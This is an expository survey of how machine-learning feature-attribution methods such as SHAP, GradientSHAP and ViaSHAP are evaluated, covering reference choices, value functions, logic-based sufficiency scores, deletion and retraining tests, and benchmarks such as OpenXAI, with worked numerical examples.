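*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) used KernelSHAP to check ViaSHAP, a neural network that computes one number per feature and adds them up to get its prediction. Its training loss combines a penalty for wrong predictions with KernelSHAP's squared error on 32 random subsets of each row's features, which has ten times the weight. For a fixed network, the numbers that minimise this squared error are the network's own Shapley values, so every prediction comes with an explanation that needs no extra computation.

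The researchers trained ViaSHAP on 25 tabular datasets and ran KernelSHAP to convergence on each trained network. They compared the two sets of values row by row, using cosine similarity and Spearman's ρ among other measures. For the ViaSHAP version with the best predictions, cosine similarity averages 0.86 across the datasets and Spearman's ρ averages 0.73. Spearman's ρ is usually lower because it counts every feature's rank equally, while cosine similarity depends mostly on the features with large values.

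Removing the network's link function, the last step that turns the sum into a probability, raises the average cosine similarity to 0.95 and the average Spearman correlation to 0.87. Four datasets illustrate how much this version's results vary. The AUC measures how well the network separates the classes, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

| Dataset | AUC | Cosine similarity | Spearman's ρ |
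|---|---|---|---|
| Pollen | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Adult | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Bank32nh | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Indian Pines | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The comparison with KernelSHAP measures only how closely the attributions match the network's Shapley values, regardless of how well the network predicts. On Pollen, the attributions match almost perfectly even though the network predicts no better than chance. They match poorly on Indian Pines, where the network predicts very well.

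ViaSHAP and its reference, KernelSHAP, minimise the same error. This does little harm to the comparison, because the attributions with the smallest error are provably the Shapley values. ViaSHAP can still fail to reach that minimum, but KernelSHAP doesn't share this weakness because it solves the regression separately for every row. Alkhatib and colleagues observed that KernelSHAP's values started far from ViaSHAP's and moved closer as KernelSHAP took more samples. This suggests that a reference with too few samples would have made ViaSHAP look less accurate than it is.

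Joint training also pushes the network towards functions whose Shapley values are easy to compute, because the second part of the loss can reach zero only if the network is additive, meaning that each feature contributes separately. Part of the high agreement may come from this. Up to a point, giving this part of the loss more weight improved the attributions without hurting the predictions, which fits this explanation. The scores are evidence about ViaSHAP's explanations of ViaSHAP networks, and the same technique might do worse on a network that someone else had trained.

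Alkhatib and colleagues compared ViaSHAP fairly with FastSHAP, an earlier method that trains a second network to explain an existing one. They had FastSHAP explain the ViaSHAP network, so both methods were estimating the same values for the same model, and ViaSHAP came significantly closer to the reference. Joseph and Raj didn't use the same model for both methods when they compared GANDALF with XGBoost. For photographs, Alkhatib and colleagues judged the attributions by removing highly ranked parts of the image and measuring how much accuracy fell. This test doesn't measure the distance to the Shapley values, so their claim to more accurate Shapley values has weaker support for photographs.

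### SAGE as a gold standard for graph patterns

Potin, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern-Based Graph Classification*, used Shapley values to judge scores that were not Shapley estimates. They studied programs that sort graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds, into two classes by the small patterns each graph contains. A quality measure scores how well a pattern separates the classes. A simple one is the absolute difference between the classes in the share of graphs that contain the pattern. Potin and colleagues compared 38 such measures on eight datasets.

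They chose SAGE, a method that estimates Shapley values for a whole dataset, as their "gold standard". In SAGE, the payoff is the classifier's performance, so each pattern's value is its share of that performance. They preferred it to SHAP because SHAP explains single predictions, while a quality measure gives each pattern one score for the whole dataset. They compared each measure's ranking with SAGE's using Kendall's τ and rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top places.

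A quality measure scores each pattern separately, while SAGE divides credit among all the patterns. Suppose patterns A and B appear in nearly the same graphs. Either one alone raises accuracy from 50 to 75 percent, and having both adds nothing more. Pattern C adds 15 points whatever else is present. The Shapley values are 12.5 points each for A and B and 15 for C. A quality measure that ranks A and B above C is right about how well each pattern separates the classes alone, but it would be penalized for disagreeing with SAGE.

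Potin and colleagues dealt with the extreme form of this problem, in which patterns occur in exactly the same graphs. Such patterns are interchangeable for a classifier, so their order in a ranking is arbitrary. In one example with six patterns, two rankings that differ only in the order of interchangeable patterns have a τ of 0.47, while two that disagree about which group is best have a τ of 0.60. The researchers therefore keep only one pattern from each interchangeable group. Patterns that occur in many, but not all, of the same graphs can still share credit, unless the grouping is loose enough to merge them.

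SAGE is a reasonable target for finding patterns that help a particular classifier. Potin and colleagues also wanted a standard that depended less on the classifier, and SAGE is less suited to that because it explains the performance of one trained model. In a second, more direct comparison, they gave a classifier the patterns that each measure ranked highest and recorded how well it classified graphs. A measure that does well on this test is useful for choosing patterns, even if its ranking differs from SAGE's.

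### What the model outputs when features are missing

Even for a method that does estimate Shapley values, "the" Shapley value is incomplete as a description of the reference. The formula needs v(S) for every subset, and the rule that supplies it is the value function. ViaSHAP's main results use a baseline, with absent features set to their averages. Two other value functions average over the data:

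- Marginal: v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the rest come from randomly chosen rows.
- Conditional: v(S) is the average output over cases in which the features in S have the same values as in x.

The difference matters when features are correlated. Suppose a model takes an applicant's debt and number of credit cards and outputs the debt as its prediction of risk. Both features are standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. One applicant has a debt of 1 and a card count of 2.

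With the marginal value function, knowing only the number of cards leaves the expected output at 0, because the model ignores the number of cards and the debt comes from a random row. Debt gets a score of 1 and the number of cards gets 0.

With the conditional value function, the number of cards is informative. People with a card count of 2 have an average debt of 0.8 · 2 = 1.6, so learning the card count first raises the expected output from 0 to 1.6, and learning the debt then lowers it to 1. In the other order, debt raises the output from 0 to 1 and cards add nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

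- debt: (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2
- cards: (0 + 1.6)/2 = 0.8

Cards now rank first, although the model never uses them. Averaged over all applicants, debt still ranks first, but its mean absolute score is only 0.58, compared with 0.32 for cards. The marginal scores are 0.80 for debt and 0 for cards.

Both calculations are correct. The marginal scores describe which inputs the model responds to, and the conditional scores describe how much can be learned about the output from each feature. The marginal version is more faithful in this example, but it runs the model on combinations that may never occur, like the impossible loans in the credit-risk studies. GradientSHAP with baselines from the data gives 1 and 0 here, so it would match a marginal reference perfectly and get a rank correlation of −1 against a conditional one.

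Changing the value function can also make a method less accurate. Alkhatib and colleagues retrained ViaSHAP with the marginal version on 14 of their datasets and compared it with a KernelSHAP reference that used the same version. The average Spearman correlation was 0.52, down from 0.87 on those datasets with the baseline version, and it was about zero on Helena and Indian Pines. The networks also predicted worse on 13 of the 14 datasets.

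### An audit of eight value functions

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight value functions on five risk datasets, including card payments from a real fraud-detection system. They explained logistic regression and LightGBM models. Different value functions usually come with different software, so differences in their results can come from the estimation method rather than the definition. To avoid this, the researchers trained the same kind of neural network to estimate Shapley values under each value function, using much the same regression loss as KernelSHAP. They then checked each network against a KernelSHAP run with many samples and the same value function.

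The table gives the share of cases in which the network and its reference had the same top feature. It also includes a result from a study in which participants rated each explanation as clear or confusing. Odds above 1 mean a value function got more "clear" ratings than average.

| Value function | Source of the absent features' values | Same top feature as the reference | Odds of a "clear" rating |
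|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | zero | 90% | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | each feature's mean | 83% | 1.17 |
| Uniform | random values within a fixed range | 86% | 0.79 |
| Marginal | random rows | 80% | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | a separate random draw for each feature | 82% | 1.52 |
| Conditional | rows resembling the present features | 63% | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | altered inputs that reach a target prediction | 53% | 1.25 |
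| Filtered conditional | rows whose predictions lie in a chosen range | 90% | 0.68 |

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the networks are accurate enough that the remaining differences reflect the definitions. This is convincing for the value functions with matches of 80 percent or more, but less so for the conditional and counterfactual versions. For those, the network often got the top feature wrong even when judged by the definition it was estimating, so estimation error may explain some of their odd behaviour.

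The conditional reference can also be wrong if v(S) is poorly estimated. A long KernelSHAP run removes the error from sampling subsets, but it would still converge to the wrong answer. Few rows match an applicant exactly on several features, so the researchers gave more weight to rows that were close. The estimate therefore depends on what counts as close.

When the researchers correlated the feature rankings from different value functions, the marginal and joint-marginal versions agreed with each other, but the zero baseline did not agree with the versions that draw on the data. Even a perfect estimator of one definition would therefore show error against a reference whose definition ranks features differently. Benchmarks that report "error against Shapley values" without naming the value function don't specify what the error measures.

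The user study had 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. None of the eight value functions reliably improved decision accuracy over showing no explanation. Several made participants more confident, and the conditional version raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 percent. Standard scores such as sparsity and deletion tests did not predict which explanations people would find clear. Clarity is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, so the joint-marginal version's lead in clarity does not justify treating it as the correct reference.

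### Minimal sufficient sets

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé, who study explanations with formal logic, make a more radical criticism. They argue that the common value functions, which average the model's output, are all unsuitable, and that SHAP can mislead even when computed exactly.

Their alternative defines relevance in terms of sufficiency. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

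*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small classifier with three features, where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 and x₃ is 0, 1 or 2. If x₁ = 1, the class is always 1. If x₁ = 0, the class is 0, 4 or 7, depending on x₂ and x₃. For the input (1, 1, 2), the class is 1. Fixing x₁ guarantees that class, but fixing x₂ and x₃ does not, so x₁ is the only relevant feature.

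To calculate the SHAP scores, they treat every input as equally likely and average the class numbers:

| Features known | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 1.42 |
| x₂ | 1.67 |
| x₃ | 0.50 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.50 |
| x₁, with or without the others | 1.00 |

Learning x₁ lowers the average if nothing or only x₂ is known, and raises it if x₃ is known. With the Shapley weights, these changes cancel:

φ₁ = (1/3)(−0.42) + (1/6)(−0.67) + (1/6)(0.50) + (1/3)(0.50) = 0

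The scores for x₂ and x₃ are 0.08 and −0.5. The only feature that can change the prediction ranks last, below the two irrelevant ones.

The example depends on treating class labels as quantities. People usually apply SHAP to the probability of a class instead. If the output is 1 for class 1 and 0 for any other class, x₁ gets a score of 0.5 and the other features get 0, which matches their relevance.

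This doesn't answer the criticism, because the same thing happens in models whose outputs are real quantities. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example with two binary features. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it is −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and 1.5 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), learning x₁ first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. The SHAP scores are therefore 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, although x₂ has no effect while x₁ is 1. Marques-Silva and colleagues have also constructed continuous functions with the same property.

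### nuSHAP and SHAP compared

Marques-Silva and his co-authors keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function, so that v(S) is 1 if the feature set S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so its score is always 0. Their program, nuSHAP, estimates these scores by adding features in random orders and noting which feature makes the set sufficient.

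Checking sufficiency over all possible inputs is too slow for complex models, so nuSHAP checks it on a sample. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled row that matches the input on those features has the same prediction as the input. To compare nuSHAP with SHAP, the researchers gave nuSHAP the same rows that SHAP had generated. They used 11 datasets, with 50 predictions from each tabular dataset and 20 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

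They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap (RBO). If A_d is the share of the top d features that two rankings have in common,

RBO = (1 − p) · (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …)

They set p to 0.5 and stopped after five places. At these settings, two rankings that share only their top feature get about 71 percent of the maximum score. The table gives the mean overlap when SHAP ranks features by absolute score, and the overlap expected from a random ranking.

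| Dataset | Features | Random ranking | nuSHAP and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| corral | 6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| dna | 180 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| adult | 14 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| connect-4 | 42 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| clean1 | 166 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

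The 2026 paper reprints these results, so the two papers report the same experiment. Both conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs. That is too strong, because the overlap is above chance on all ten tables and about 40 times the chance value on dna. On most of the datasets, though, the overlap is still far too low for either ranking to replace the other.

Marques-Silva and colleagues also find it surprising that the overlap never reaches 1. It probably can't, because the sum seems to stop after five places. Two identical rankings would then score 0.97, or 0.94 with only four features. The highest values in the experiment are 0.97 on mux6 and 0.94 on iris, so some of the rankings probably matched completely.

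Ties may also lower the overlap. If a prediction has one relevant feature, nuSHAP gives all the others exactly 0, so their order is arbitrary. SHAP could match nuSHAP on the relevant feature and still score only about 0.69 on a large table.

nuSHAP uses about 2,900 sampled images to explain each MNIST prediction. With 784 pixels per image, a small group of pixels may look sufficient only because no sampled image contradicts it. The researchers acknowledge that such explanations are accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model, yet they also write that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead. That guarantee holds only for the sampled data, so the low overlap on MNIST can't show which program describes the network better.

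### Two definitions of importance

Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading if it is nonzero for an irrelevant feature or zero for a relevant one. SHAP produces misleading scores by that definition, but whether they mislead a user depends on what the user wants to know.

Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor or a high income. Half of applicants have a guarantor and, independently, half have a high income. One applicant has a guarantor and a low income. The guarantor is enough for approval, so income is irrelevant and nuSHAP gives it 0. Exact SHAP scores for the decision are 0.375 for the guarantor and −0.125 for income. The negative score is also correct, because a low income makes approval less likely for someone whose other details are unknown. The scores differ because sufficiency concerns what guarantees this decision, while SHAP divides the difference between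 this decision and the average one among the features.

This reply answers the objection that SHAP's theory is wrong, but it doesn't help a user who treats a SHAP ranking as a list of features that could change the outcome. In the two-feature model above, that user would change x₂ first and find that it has no effect.

Relevance also has drawbacks. One rare combination of values is enough to make a feature relevant, even if the feature makes no difference for any real applicant. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025), the critics describe their own value function as coarse. It gives 0 to every set of features that fails to guarantee the prediction, although one such set may rule out many more of the inputs that would change the prediction than another.

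Huang and colleagues therefore propose scores that count how many such inputs each feature helps to exclude. On a dataset about repeat offending, they compared these scores with an older logic-based method that ranks features by how often they occur in minimal sufficient sets. The two methods often chose different top features, even though both give a feature a score above zero only if it is relevant. For one prisoner, the new scores, the older ones and SHAP all ranked the same four features highest, including age and prison violations, but not in the same order.

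## Deletion tests as another choice of reference

A deletion test involves no second attribution method, so researchers often offer it as the way out of circularity. The tester alters the features that a ranking puts first and measures how much the model's output changes. If the ranking is faithful, altering a few of them should change the output a lot. Joseph and Raj's noise test of GANDALF was a deletion test.

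Two scores are common. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in the probability of the class that the model first predicted. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, define it for N texts as

AOPC(k) = (1/N) · Σ (p(xᵢ) − p(x̃ᵢ))

where x̃ᵢ is text i after someone has altered its top k percent of words. Other versions average this over several values of k. A higher AOPC is better. The other score plots the remaining probability against the number of altered features and takes the area under the curve (AUC), so lower is better. This AUC has nothing to do with the one that measures how well a classifier separates two classes.

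Suppose a model gives a film review a 90 percent probability of being positive, and altering the three top-ranked words one after another lowers this to 50, 30 and 20 percent. The average drop is 57 points and the average remaining probability is 33 percent. The two always add up to the original 90, so the same ranking does best on both scores if they use the same steps and the same kind of alteration. How the words are altered matters much more than which score is used.

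### Three ways to alter a word, three winners

Ju and colleagues trained BERT to classify the film reviews in SST-2 and explained its predictions with leave-one-out and two newer methods, Marg and HEDGE. Marg replaces a word with alternatives that are likely in that position according to BERT, weighted by their likelihood. HEDGE splits the text into smaller and smaller spans. It scores a span by replacing all the other words with padding tokens, which carry no meaning, and measuring how far the prediction is from the decision boundary.

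The paper that introduced HEDGE used AOPC with deleted words, and the one that introduced Marg used AUC with replacement words from BERT. Ju and colleagues ran both tests on all three methods, then swapped the alterations, so that AOPC used BERT's replacements and AUC used deletion. They also added a padding test designed to suit HEDGE.

| Test | Better score | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
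| Deletion, AOPC | higher | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Deletion, AUC | lower | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replacement, AOPC | higher | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replacement, AUC | lower | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| Padding, AOPC | higher | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
| Padding, AUC | higher | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

Each method ranks first when the test alters words much as the method does. Ju and colleagues explain this by arguing that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. A test that deletes one word and records the drop in probability computes that word's leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out then ranks first by definition, and other methods score lower when they differ from it. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure the similarity between two attribution methods instead of faithfulness.

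The padding result is weaker evidence for this than the others because the test not only used padding tokens but also altered the words that each method ranked lowest instead of highest. It therefore measured whether the top words are enough for the prediction, while the other tests measured whether the prediction depends on them. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Among the other results, Marg's lead in AOPC under replacement is also thin, at 0.013, and Ju and colleagues give no error ranges.

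### The best attribution for each test

There is a mathematical version of the same point. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define a score called infidelity. Let I be the amounts that a test subtracts from the features, so that the altered input is x − I, and let Φ be the attribution. Then

INFD = average over I of (I₁Φ₁ + … + IₙΦₙ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

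The sum is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Lower infidelity is better. The test's designer chooses the distribution of I, and Yeh and colleagues derive the attribution that minimises infidelity for each choice.

One deletion test sets a single random feature to zero and leaves the others unchanged. For feature i, the error is the squared difference between xᵢΦᵢ and the drop in output. This error is zero, the lowest possible, when xᵢΦᵢ equals the drop, which is the leave-one-out score.

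The table applies four of their cases to the earlier function x₁·x₂² + 0.2·x₁ at the input (1, 1). The Shapley value ranks x₁ first for this function, but GradientSHAP with a zero baseline ranks x₂ first.

| What the test does | Attribution with the lowest infidelity | Scores (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one feature very slightly | gradient | 1.2, 2.0 |
| Sets one feature to zero | leave-one-out | 1.2, 1.0 |
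| Sets random groups to zero, with KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley value | 0.7, 0.5 |
| Sets all features to zero at once | any whose scores add up to the change in output | any pair with a sum of 1.2 |

Halving x₁ lowers the output by 0.6 and halving x₂ lowers it by 0.75, so a test that halves features supports GradientSHAP's order, while one that sets them to zero supports the Shapley order. The supported order changes at a reduction of 80 percent. The test in the last row amounts to Captum's error check, which both methods pass.

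Even a test that moved the input to GradientSHAP's own random baselines would not generally rank GradientSHAP best. Like GradientSHAP, the attribution that minimises infidelity combines gradients along the lines to those baselines, but it weights them differently.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a broader explanation of why methods do well on some tests and badly on others. They show that eight common methods all approximate the model with a linear function near the input. The methods differ in how they measure the error and in the neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs used to fit the function. KernelSHAP fits the function to inputs with random groups of features set to zero. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, uses a neighbourhood of Gaussian noise. Integrated Gradients uses points on the line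 from zero to the input and matches the model's gradients instead of its outputs.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Even if an explanation fits the model well in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear approximation to the whole model. The theorem is trivial for a linear model, because that error is zero. For other models, it rules out an explanation that is best everywhere, but it doesn't make all tests equally sensible. The proof constructs the second neighbourhood around an input where the explanation fails, and that input may look nothing like real data.

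Their experiments show the effect with ordinary alterations. They trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy from 20 features, then altered the features each method ranked lowest. A smaller change in output counted as better. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best, but when they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did. The eight methods they tested did not include GradientSHAP, but it belongs with the first group because it multiplies gradients by the difference from a baseline.

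Even a linear model produces this split. Suppose f = 2·x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 3). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3, so x₂ is more important. But adding noise to x₁ changes the output twice as much as adding the same noise to x₂, so by that test x₁ is more important. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that for linear models, Integrated Gradients is among the optimal methods if the deletion test uses zeros, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal if it adds uniform noise. They also ranked more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the order changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted pixels.

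### A method trained on the test

If a test determines the best attribution, one can train a method to do well on that test without deriving the method from theory. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) did this for the area under the insertion curve, which tracks how the model's output recovers as features are added back to an empty input, highest-ranked first. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to score the features. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-scoring features, masks the rest and passes the result through the original model, whose weights stay fixed. The second network learns to choose scores that keep the model's output on the masked input close to its output on the full input.

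Møller and colleagues report that Ra-NEM scores higher on faithfulness than other methods. They define faithfulness by insertion and deletion curves, which the training targeted, so this result shows that the training worked but not that the curves measure the right thing. They also report good results on other measures, including a check that randomises the model's parameters. These results are better evidence because the training did not target those measures.

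Their analysis also shows that a single ranking can be optimal at every length only if the best set of n features is always part of the best set of n + 1. Suppose a model with three features outputs 1 whenever it has both x₂ and x₃, 0.5 when it has x₁ but not both of the others, and 0 otherwise. The best single feature is x₁, but the best pair is x₂ and x₃, so no ranking is optimal at both lengths. Choosing a ranking by the area under the curve therefore means accepting a worse result at one length for a better result at another.

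### What a deletion test does prove

Ju and colleagues go too far when they reduce deletion tests to a comparison between attribution methods. A leave-one-out score also records what the model did when a word was missing. They rely on such a record themselves in another experiment, where they trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a text and then replaced the questions with empty strings. The model gave the same answer in 64 percent of cases. They concluded that it did not need the question in those cases, which is convincing without any theory of attribution.

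GradientSHAP also measures a property of the model, since it uses the model's own gradients. But few users need to know an average gradient over random points between an applicant and a baseline. Many want to know what the model would predict if the applicant had less debt, and lowering the debt in the input can show them. The same argument applies to ablating a network's internal features.

The test must therefore fit the purpose of the explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what it claims about the model. They express eight existing tests in a common form with three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons. In their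 view, each choice needs a justification based on the setting.

Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Baseline Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A late payment adds 3 points by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives each of the first two factors 2 points, so a notice with two reasons names the late payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

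Leave-one-out would identify the right factors for an applicant looking for errors in the file. But if either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, the same problem as with a loan's grade and sub-grade. So Shanklin and colleagues don't propose it as the general rule.

### When the altered input is the problem

As in GANDALF's noise test, the output may drop partly because the altered inputs are unlike the training data. The drop is still measured correctly, but it no longer shows that the model used the deleted features in its original prediction.

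Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found that the method of deletion strongly affected test results for a classifier of breast MRI scans. They deleted image patches in order of importance and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. When they replaced the patches with a black far darker than anything in the test scans, the best method scored 0.346 and a random ranking 0.355. When they blocked the network's attention to the patches instead, which removes them from the calculation, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. The black patches apparently damaged the prediction wherever they were, which hid most of the difference between good and random rankings.

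Poolpol and colleagues also conclude that the order of the methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their figures give this less support. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two methods with all four replacements. They swapped first and second place, but the differences between them were smaller than the margin of error.

Picard and colleagues found that none of the common replacements for deleted pixels both removed information and produced realistic images. The better a replacement removed information, the less the image resembled the data. Insertion tests gave more stable rankings than deletion tests, but this doesn't make them more trustworthy, because they start from an image made entirely of replacement values and about 80 percent of the score builds up while the image is still unlike the data. For most replacements, ResNet-50 confidently assigned a class even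 to this starting image. Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement image for each model that keeps the model's second-to-last layer close to zero, which improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping images realistic.

### Retraining after deletion

Another remedy is to train new models on the altered inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked share with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the result. If the ranking is good, the new networks should be less accurate.

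"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" reports a control experiment that replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified 76.7 percent of the intact test photographs correctly, but only 0.5 percent of the altered ones. Networks trained on altered photographs classified 63.5 percent of them correctly. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images rather than from the loss of useful information.

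By this test, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were no better than random rankings. But ROAR evaluates a different model from the one the attribution explained, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If the original network used only annual income, for example, the retrained one could use monthly income instead and predict just as well, which would make a faithful attribution look worthless. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on image attributions, therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

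Retraining also lets the network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If an attribution marks exactly the pixels of a bird, deleting them leaves a bird-shaped gap that the new network can learn to recognize.

The shape of the deleted area affects the score even when the ranking contains no information. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted 90 percent of each image in a set of bird photographs. Retrained networks were still 62 percent accurate when the deleted pixels were chosen at random, but only 5 percent accurate when they formed a random rectangle of the same area. ROAR would therefore rate the random rectangle as a far better explanation than the random pixels.

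Song and colleagues then blurred the maps produced by real attribution methods. Blurring uses no information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons for ROAD, a later version meant to reduce such distortions. This is weaker evidence against these tests than the rectangle result, because blurring can make a ranking more accurate by averaging out noise. These experiments all used images, and the bias towards connected areas has no obvious equivalent in a table, where the order of the columns is arbitrary.

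Cai and colleagues trace ROAR's poor results for Integrated Gradients partly to negative scores. Some pixels lower the probability of the predicted class because they are even stronger evidence for another class. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so these negative pixels stay in the image, and the new network can use them to recognise the original class. Hooker and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they squared the scores, which removes the signs, the basic methods did slightly better than random.

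Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's final layer. This preserves most of the original model and takes about a hundredth of the computation. They count it in the test's favour that Integrated Gradients now beats SmoothGrad and plain gradients, as they expected from theory. That reasoning is circular if the test is then used to decide which method is best. The test also fills in missing pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which gives it an advantage over the other two methods.

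Their ImageNet comparison includes GradientSHAP under its original name, expected gradients. They score each method by the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top-ranked pixels and one for removing the pixels with the largest absolute attributions, so higher is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T, a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
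| GradientSHAP | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy inputs | 30.1 | 30.1 |

GradientSHAP does much worse than the noisy version of Integrated Gradients in the deletion test on both networks. If the test ranks the two methods correctly, a researcher who used GradientSHAP as the reference ranking would penalise the better method wherever they disagree.

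## Models whose correct ranking is known

Researchers who use attribution methods or deletion tests have to infer what a trained model does. They can avoid this by designing the model or its training data. If they know in advance that an output depends on x₁ and x₂ but not on x₃, they can check whether an attribution method finds this. The check doesn't rely on another attribution method, so it can be used to test GradientSHAP itself.

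This approach still needs a definition of importance, even for a model so simple that one can read every number in it.

### Coefficients and contributions

The model f = 3·x₁ + 2·x₂ + x₃ has coefficients 3, 2 and 1, so ranking the features by coefficient puts x₁ first. At the input (1, 2, 5) with a baseline of zero, each feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. The contributions are 3, 4 and 5, so ranking by contribution puts x₃ first. The two rankings are in opposite order, so Kendall's τ between them is −1.

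Both rankings are correct. A coefficient is the change in output when a feature rises by one unit, while a contribution is the feature's share of the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Plain gradients return the coefficients. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP return the contributions, which also depend on the baseline.

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, chose coefficients. OpenXAI is a benchmark that scores attribution methods on tables such as credit applications. One of its two model types is logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability p. The benchmark treats the weights wᵢ as the ground truth. The gradient for feature i is

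∂p/∂xᵢ = wᵢ · p · (1 − p)

The factor p·(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so plain gradients always rank the features as the weights do. This guarantees them a perfect score on the benchmark. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the weights over 1,000 test rows.

| Method | HELOC (home-equity credit) | Adult (income) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 |
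| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.876 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.319 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.215 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Integrated Gradients almost certainly got a perfect score because OpenXAI used a version that leaves out the multiplication by xᵢ − x′ᵢ and so averages plain gradients. With the multiplication and a zero baseline, it ranks the features of a logistic regression exactly as gradient times input does, and that method scored only 0.291 on HELOC. GradientSHAP is not in the benchmark, but it would also score 1.000 without the multiplication. In its standard form, it would probably score about as badly as SHAP.

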